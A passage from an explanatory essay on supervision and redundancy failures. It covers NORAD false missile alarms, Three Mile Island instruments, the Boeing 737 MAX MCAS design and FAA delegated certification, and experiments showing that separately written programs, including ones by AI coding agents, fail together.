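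The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, also sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, where officers could compare them with NORAD's analysis. This check was only partly independent of NORAD, because other radars, including those that tracked land-based Soviet missiles, reported only to NORAD. To check a warning of a land-based missile attack, SAC had direct data from the satellites but relied on NORAD for the radar data.

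On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live warning screens. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office report, attributes this to test data that entered the live computers by mistake. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that was testing the computers had somehow transferred the attack to the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure.

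The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later National Security Archive publication. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the picture matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The warning appeared at more than one command post, so it did not look like a local fault. But the posts all displayed output from the same NORAD computers, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack.

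Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war, without him on board. Bomber crews went to their planes. The officers decided against further action when the satellites did not confirm any launches. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes from their appearance to assess that no attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and advocacy group, gives six minutes.

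Even six minutes may be too long. In an account that the National Security Archive quotes, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a night-time call reporting a massive Soviet attack. He knew the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before he planned to wake the president, he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dated the episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980.

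### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose officers had no sign of a launch. SAC's bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

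Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The simulated attack of November would have passed the last two of these checks, since it was realistic and appeared on several displays at once. Only the comparison with the sensors could expose both kinds of error.

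The fault was in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously, even when nothing was happening, so that the recipients would know the line was working. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, at random. NORAD's own displays were correct because the fault came after the analysis. Its officers could see what should have been sent but, like the operators at Three Mile Island, had no way to see what the equipment had actually done.

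On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Seven months after the November incident, engineers had again tested equipment that could alert nuclear forces. They traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, but Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter that it had not failed again under test. A later engineering analysis nevertheless identified the chip as the cause, showing that a component with an intermittent fault can pass its own tests and still fail in service.

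NORAD added software that checked each outgoing message against its source data, and a display that showed what the other command posts were receiving. It also removed the field for the number of missiles from the messages used to test the line. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. NORAD also built a separate $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs to keep test data out of the live system.

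The investigators disagreed about how dangerous the incidents had been. Hart and Goldwater thought the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had evaluated the data correctly. GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations with Moscow had been worse.

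Sagan's point also limits the comparison with Three Mile Island. A surprise attack outside a crisis was unlikely, so the officers had reason to doubt the warning before they looked at the sensors. The operators, however, had good reason to expect a valve to close when its power stopped, which made the false indication easier to believe. Direct data helped the officers, but comparing the two cases does not reveal how much of the difference in outcome was due to it.

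### Displays that stop changing

NORAD's constant messages let command posts detect a broken line. If a command post had received messages only during an attack, it could not have told a broken line from the absence of an attack. But the regular messages used the format of an attack warning, so a small error could turn one into a false alarm. The new format still tested the line and removed most of that risk.

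The digital alarm unit in Leveson's example lacked a signal of this kind, and its screens froze when it failed. The old analogue unit went blank when it failed, but this was not one of its alarm functions, so staff who compared the two units by those functions could easily overlook the loss. An on-screen clock that advanced every second would have made a freeze visible if the same software drew both the clock and the alarms. If a separate circuit ran the clock, it could keep going while the alarms were frozen.

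An instrument can also give outdated information without failing completely. At Three Mile Island, the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. An operator reading its list would have seen an accurate but outdated record of the plant's condition.

### Alarm overload

Adding instruments can make a control room harder to use. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators on duty, later told the President's Commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave them no useful information. According to the Commission, the plant's designers, Burns and Roe, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. They had also put some of the most relevant indicators on the back of the control panel.

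A correct indicator doesn't help if operators don't notice it. Early in the Three Mile Island accident, two lights showed that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Someone discovered the closed valves after eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

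Missile warning officers also dealt with many false indications. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences about events that posed no threat, and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences, about 12 a day. Hart and Goldwater explain that the sensors had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up many harmless events. More sensors of the same kind would have added to the officers' work.

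At Three Mile Island, however, the operators did look at the relief valve's light and believed it. Connecting that light to a sensor on the valve would have given them the missing measurement without adding an alarm or a lamp, and would have made the hot pipe and the water in the sump easier to understand. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit the number of alarms, but not to leave an existing light connected to the wrong signal.

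The NRC adopted this remedy after the accident. The NRC's *Task IID reactor coolant system relief and safety valves testing requirements* records that its action plan called on all licensed plants and applicants for operating licences to show the position of these valves in the control room. The requirement covered both the relief valves and the safety valves, which also release excess pressure.

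Missing measurements are easier to identify after an accident than before one. A power station has a great many valves, and the operators at Three Mile Island also lacked a direct measurement of the water around the core. One way to choose what to measure is to start with each controller's responsibilities, as one step in STPA does. If operators have to close the block valve when the relief valve sticks open, they need to know the relief valve's actual position, but the light showed only whether the valve was powered. Designers could have worked this out before the plant opened, and they had another chance when the valve stuck a year before the accident.

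## The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and delegated certification

The operators at Three Mile Island had no instrument that measured the relief valve's position. The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had two sensors for a critical measurement, but one of its automatic systems used only one at a time. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board.

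Supervision failed at two levels. The pilots were supposed to supervise the automatic system in flight, and the FAA was supposed to supervise Boeing during certification. The FAA had authorised some of Boeing's own employees to do part of the checking.

### What MCAS did

Much of the detailed evidence comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate.

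MCAS used a sensor that measures the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without a command from the pilots, most of whom did not know MCAS existed.

A false high reading had the same effect as a true one. The pilots could bring the nose back up, but MCAS then reset and, if the reading was still high, pushed the nose down again. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with MCAS: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands, and its authority (how far it could move the stabiliser).

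Boeing expected the pilots to correct any malfunction. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds, and that it did not examine repeated false activations. Boeing classified the hazard as "Major", below "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic". Yet in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Analysts using STPA would have listed the nose-down command as unsafe even if they expected pilots to correct it.

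### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. Indonesian investigators later concluded that the sensor was misaligned (Bellamy, 2019). On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely.

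The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, including those for disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. He did not mention that the stabiliser had moved unexpectedly or that the crew had used the cutout switches. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the Indonesian accident report, notes that nobody corrected the fault after this incomplete entry.

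The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. The sensor again gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The crew needed to know about the stabiliser, but what they knew of the earlier flight came from the previous captain's incomplete account.

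Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with no known technical problems. Soon after take-off, its left sensor also began giving false readings. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* (2023), gave the repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause. The NTSB found that the sensor's vane, the part that turns with the airflow, had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird.

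The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### Why the second sensor did not help

On both aircraft, comparing the left sensor with the right one could have exposed the fault. The two faults had unrelated causes, a misaligned replacement and a bird strike, and each affected only the left sensor. But MCAS did not compare the two readings, so the right sensor gave no protection.

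If two sensors disagree, the software cannot determine from their readings alone which one is wrong, so a system that must keep working needs a third source of information. MCAS is easier to protect because an aircraft in normal flight does not need it, and the software can leave the stabiliser alone when the sensors disagree. In Boeing's redesign, according to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can always overcome its command by pulling on the control column.

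Comparing the two sensors makes MCAS unavailable more often. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor gives a false reading on one flight in 100,000, independently of the other. The old design would act on a false reading once in 100,000 flights. The new one would switch MCAS off about twice as often, because a fault in either sensor is enough. Both sensors would fail together only once in 10 billion flights. However, the comparison would not detect the error if a mechanic misaligned both sensors in the same way.

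Boeing had intended the MAX to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. This alert, called AOA Disagree, was a standard feature of the approved design, but the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which more than 80% of the fleet lacked. Boeing tested the software in July 2015 without noticing the problem, then discovered it in August 2017, a few months after airlines began flying the aircraft. It decided to wait until 2020 to fix the alert, and prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it.

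A year after the discovery, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. A pilot who trusted the manual would have taken the absence of an alert to mean that the sensors agreed. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

A working alert might have led mechanics in Jakarta to the newly fitted sensor. It would have been less useful to the crew of flight 610, who had never heard of MCAS and had no reason to connect a sensor disagreement with the stabiliser's movements. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that pilots needed a display showing each time MCAS engaged and what it did to the aircraft. In 2012 Boeing had considered an indicator that would light only when MCAS failed to activate. It would have stayed dark in both accidents, because MCAS was activating as designed.

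In 2013, a Boeing engineer also suggested adding a calculated airspeed that pilots could compare with the measured one. Boeing already used this form of analytical redundancy on the 787. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it might have forced pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

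### How the FAA delegated its checks

The FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme lets approved companies do certification work on the agency's behalf. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, an article on the aviation blog View from the Wing, describes how the programme works at Boeing. Ordinary engineering and production groups supply data to the ODA unit, whose members decide whether a design or aircraft complies with the rules. They legally represent the FAA, but Boeing employs them. The FAA supervises and audits the unit.

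Unit members therefore have access to information that the FAA lacks, but they may have reasons not to pass it on. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of those who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Transportation Committee, which called them *authorised representatives*, traced several pieces of information that they knew about.

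| Date | What people at Boeing knew or decided | What the committee found about the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS. At least four authorised representatives knew of this result | No evidence that anyone told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and training. A representative agreed | No evidence that the representative told the FAA |
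| March 2016 | Managers gave MCAS more authority to move the stabiliser at low speed | Officials who approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know about the change |
| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about false sensor readings and repeated activation | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that the disagreement alert did not work on most aircraft. A representative agreed to delay the repair | The representative did not tell the FAA |

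Hours after managers approved the redesign of MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it delete MCAS from the manual that explains the aircraft's systems to pilots, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials responsible learned about the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing also did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if MCAS or its sensor failed.

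Senior people inside Boeing also lacked important information. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how slowly the test pilot had responded. He had relied on the advice of engineers who did not report to him.

### What other investigations found

AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, similarly found that Boeing did not submit certification documents showing that it had significantly increased MCAS's ability to lower the nose.

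However, according to Courthouse News, the Inspector General found that FAA staff involved in flight testing had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. This makes it harder to blame the problem entirely on Boeing's silence. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that FAA officials concentrated on areas they considered risky, including the larger engines and the landing gear.

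*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a later audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. The OIG also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

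At the FAA's request, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of NASA and aviation regulators from several countries, examined the certification. It found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). An engineer could therefore approve each document without seeing how the sensor, the repeated commands and the pilots' response combined. The panel also concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it (AIN, 2019, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*).

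### The dispute over crews and maintenance

Some investigators thought these accounts gave too little weight to the crews and airlines. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB accepted that MCAS had played a part in the crash of flight 302, but also blamed the crew's handling of the emergency and the airline's poor preparation. It thought the Ethiopian investigators had been wrong to focus on MCAS alone. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's actions, especially between the sensor breaking and MCAS activating.

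There is evidence for these criticisms. The captain of flight 302 had reportedly not trained in his airline's MAX simulator, and the first officer had only 207 hours on 737s. The NTSB pointed out that Boeing had told every MAX operator about MCAS four months before the crash. Pilots' ignorance of MCAS therefore explains the Lion Air accident better than the Ethiopian one.

Lion Air's maintenance was also poor. The mechanic gave investigators photographs meant to document his work on the sensor, but they showed a different aircraft.

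Inexperience does not fully explain what happened. The captain of flight 610 had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, and his first officer more than 4,200. The crew of the flight from Denpasar recovered, but they needed a third pilot to supply the solution. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that pilots must be able to handle emergencies, but manufacturers should first design aircraft without hidden traps.

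Better crews and mechanics might well have prevented one or both accidents, but that would not justify the original design. Boeing relied on pilots to respond within seconds and had a test result suggesting that even its own pilots might take longer. Bird strikes and maintenance errors will continue to damage sensors however well pilots are trained.

### Could the FAA have done the work itself?

Defenders of delegation argue that a regulator cannot duplicate a manufacturer's technical staff. View from the Wing reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, with fewer than 100 historically assigned to Boeing, while Boeing has roughly 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. The people who created a design usually understand it best. If the FAA did all the work itself, the checks could be slower and done by people who knew less.

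Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, were more cautious than their Democratic colleagues. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), they argued that the FAA had followed its process, and that the FAA and Boeing now needed to reconsider the assumptions behind its decisions.

The shortage of engineers does not explain the failures over MCAS, though it is a good argument against abolishing delegation. Boeing recorded in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. Boeing told the committee that it had no record of sharing those documents with the FAA and that the rules did not require it to. A duty to disclose such results would have added little to the FAA's workload, although its staff would still have needed enough expertise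 to recognise their importance.

Moving a test from Boeing to the FAA does not make it independent if Boeing can still influence it. While recertifying the MAX after the accidents, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing inappropriately influenced this testing.

### Reform and the return of delegation

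Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which, among other measures, lets the FAA impose larger fines on manufacturers that put undue pressure on members of an ODA unit. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes two earlier cases of alleged undue pressure, which Boeing settled for a total of $1.21 million. That is far less than the $200 million or more that simulator training could have cost Boeing under the Southwest contract. Larger fines give Boeing a stronger reason not to pressure unit members, but the FAA still has to find out when it happens.

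Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Transportation Committee, promised to press the FAA to apply the Act without delay (House Transportation Committee, 2021). The Inspector General made 14 recommendations in February 2021, and the FAA accepted them all. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule for certifying changes to existing aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology. This is relevant to MCAS, which was new software on an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967.

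The FAA kept Boeing's ODA in place throughout, but in 2019 it took back the job of issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX. This certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. From 2022 the FAA's own inspectors also issued it for the 787, which had production defects.

FAA officials tried to return the task to Boeing in August 2023. The Inspector General found that they had used no objective criteria, that problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the decision on the 787 was based on only three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA did not go ahead with the return.

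In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From 29 September 2025, it checked Boeing's work more systematically than before. Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for the MAX and the 787 in alternate weeks, so the FAA could compare Boeing's findings with its own. On 17 July 2026, in *After Months of Safety Review, FAA Allows Boeing to Resume Issuing Certificates for New Airplanes*, the FAA (2026) reported that the two sets of findings had been comparable over eight months of inspections. Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates on 20 July, while the FAA continued to inspect and audit its production.

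This trial provides better evidence than the three inspections of 2023, because the FAA could compare its own findings with Boeing's. But the two groups certified different aircraft, and Boeing's staff presumably knew which weeks they were certifying. A stronger test would have had FAA inspectors re-examine a random selection of aircraft that Boeing had already passed, without telling Boeing in advance which ones.

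The trial also concerned production, but the main failure with MCAS was in its design. An inspector comparing a new MAX with its approved plans in 2018 would have found MCAS connected as Boeing intended. However, a final inspection could have revealed the fault in the disagreement alert before Boeing delivered the aircraft, if it had tested the alert instead of relying on Boeing's paperwork. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told Congress that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design it had to work on every aircraft.

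## Experiments on whether separately built programs and AI models fail together

Comparing two sensors would have protected the 737 MAX because a bird that hits one sensor usually leaves the other intact. Copying a program gives no such protection, since both copies contain the same mistakes. Engineers have therefore had different people write the second program and, more recently, have used a different AI model to write it or to check the first model's work. Researchers can test whether such a check is independent by running both versions on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together.

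In *N-version programming*, an idea from the late 1970s, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a voter passes on the output that most of them produce. If there are only two versions and they disagree, there is no majority, but a comparator can still detect the disagreement. By the mid-1980s, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways ran two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when their results differed. Here each version is a component, and the voter or comparator is its supervisor.

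Engineers who expected large gains in reliability from this method assumed that the versions would fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 student programmers, nine from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a version of the same program, part of an anti-missile system, from the same specification. The program takes up to 100 simulated radar echoes, tests 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

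The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They had also corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, so that unclear wording was less likely to cause shared mistakes. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers used a different set of tests for each program, because using the same set for all of them would have filtered out shared faults.

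All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Each program produced 241 results per input, and it failed on an input if any result differed from that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. In two earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an output was correct if two versions agreed on it, so they could not have noticed an error that both versions made.

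Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. If failures are independent, the probability P₀ that no version fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ), and the probability P₁ that exactly one version fails is the sum of the terms P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). Two or more versions therefore fail together with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁, which is about 127 in a million according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on Shape of Code, a software researcher's blog.

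Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many.

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Shared teaching at one university does not explain the result. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently at the same rates, they would be expected to fail together on fewer than one input in the whole experiment. This pair is extreme, but all the common faults in the researchers' preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities.

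About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Several came from misunderstandings of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer tested for only one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

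The same misconception did not always produce the same failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake made their programs fail together on only eight inputs.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

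The critics argued that the students had not followed a proper development process and that 200 tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that they had used the method of the earlier UCLA experiments, and that the students had done their own testing before the 200 tests. The students' programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. The published average for one UCLA experiment was 27%, although Knight and Leveson acknowledged that its test cases might have been unusually difficult.

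Avizienis and his colleagues also pointed to a later UCLA study of six programs. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. But different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's programs, some of the faults behind joint failures were in unrelated parts of the code. Counting identical faults therefore does not test independence, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA team had tested it another way.

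The critics also thought the task was too small to allow much variety, since its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA's specification left programmers fewer choices because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. Both programs were small by industrial standards, so neither experiment reveals much about large systems.

Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed when most versions were wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways. One critic objected that only matching errors produce a wrong output. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, and that voting on each of the 241 results separately gave the same figures. Their reply is right for an interceptor that must launch within seconds, but on a railway where disagreement turns the signals red, two programs that are wrong in different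 ways still stop the train.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes a NASA-led experiment in which programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The team included both Knight and John Kelly, one of their critics, which makes the result harder to attribute to one side's methods.

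Extra versions can still reduce failures, and neither experiment showed otherwise. In the 1986 experiment, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on about 40, a reduction of about 94%. If versions with those individual failure rates had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on only about one input in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the risk about fortyfold.

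### Why difficult inputs make programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Let q be the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on a particular input. If two programmers are chosen at random, both of their programs fail on that input with probability q². Averaging over all the inputs, where E stands for the average, gives

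P(both fail) = E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q).

Multiplying the two programs' failure rates gives (E[q])², which omits the variance of q, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. Because a variance is never negative, the product is never higher than the probability that two randomly chosen versions both fail on the same input. It is exact only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose half of all programmers get the same 1% of inputs wrong, and nobody gets the others wrong. Then q, the proportion of programmers who get a given input wrong, is 0.5 for that 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest.

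| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate of one version | 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Joint failure rate if versions were independent | 0.005² | 0.000025 |
| Actual joint failure rate | 0.01 × 0.5² | 0.0025 |

The two programs fail together a hundred times as often as predicted. If one program fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too, instead of 0.5%.

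In this example, a comparator would still detect at least half of the first program's failures. Majority voting among three programs would not reduce failures, because two or more of the three would be wrong on half of the difficult inputs, the same rate as a single program. If 60% of programmers got each difficult input wrong, a majority of three would be wrong on 64.8% of them, which is worse than a single program.

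Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case, using input difficulties they assumed for illustration. In this case, programs fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Getting the system's failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but 17 under the model.

The model describes the average over many randomly chosen pairs of programs. A particular pair may do much better, and could even fail on completely separate inputs. The same algebra also supports deliberately choosing versions that differ. If one program comes from each of two groups whose failure proportions on an input are q₁ and q₂, the probability that both fail is E[q₁]E[q₂] plus the covariance of q₁ and q₂. If the inputs that are hard for one group tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two versions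 fail together less often than independence predicts. Developing the versions in separate offices does not guarantee a negative covariance, as the Virginia and Irvine programs demonstrated.

Engineers can measure joint failures directly instead of assuming that failures are independent, but only if joint failures are frequent enough to observe. For critical aircraft systems, the FAA's standard has in practice meant no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

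### Repeating the experiment with AI programmers

Cost was the other obstacle to N-version programming, since three versions cost roughly three times as much as one. Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can now write programs cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

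On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. If the other 21 had failed independently, their failure rates implied that two or more would fail together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these 21 programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these 121 pairs combined programs from different agent systems or in different programming languages.

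Most of the overlap came from another mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, a program should find the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger, for instance when the points are close together but almost in a line.

Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. The other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Voting did little against the common mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. Among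 single programs, 56% had no failures, compared with 68% of groups.

OpenAI's Codex agent wrote 11 programs that passed the acceptance tests, and none of them had any failures. For this task, picking one of them would have been better than voting among randomly chosen programs, but nobody could have known that without the reference program. The experiment also covers only one task, with one program from each combination of agent, model and language.

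Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, and discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. They then compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement it would have given if the solutions had failed independently.

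| Solutions in the vote | Fully correct | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | – |
| 3, from all models | 90% | 43% |
| 5, from all models | 91% | 44% |
| 5, from different models | 91% | 44% |
| 5, from the same model | 94% | 24% |

Using different models increased the benefit of voting far more than changing the programming language did. Asking a model to reason step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference. The solutions were even more likely to fail together on inputs at a problem's limits, such as the largest permitted values.

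Groups of solutions from a single model gained the least from voting but were correct most often. Nogueira and colleagues explain that a group of strong solutions can be very reliable even when voting adds little. Adding a weak model for variety can therefore be worse than using a strong one several times.

The calculation of how well the vote would do if the models failed independently treats all tests of a given kind as equally difficult. According to the Eckhardt–Lee model, any variation in difficulty would then look like dependence, even between programs written by people with nothing in common. The shortfall in the table still matters to anyone relying on the vote, but it does not prove that the models share training data or ways of reasoning. Many of the models were small or fairly old by 2026, so the percentages may differ for the strongest models.

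### Different models, the same wrong answers

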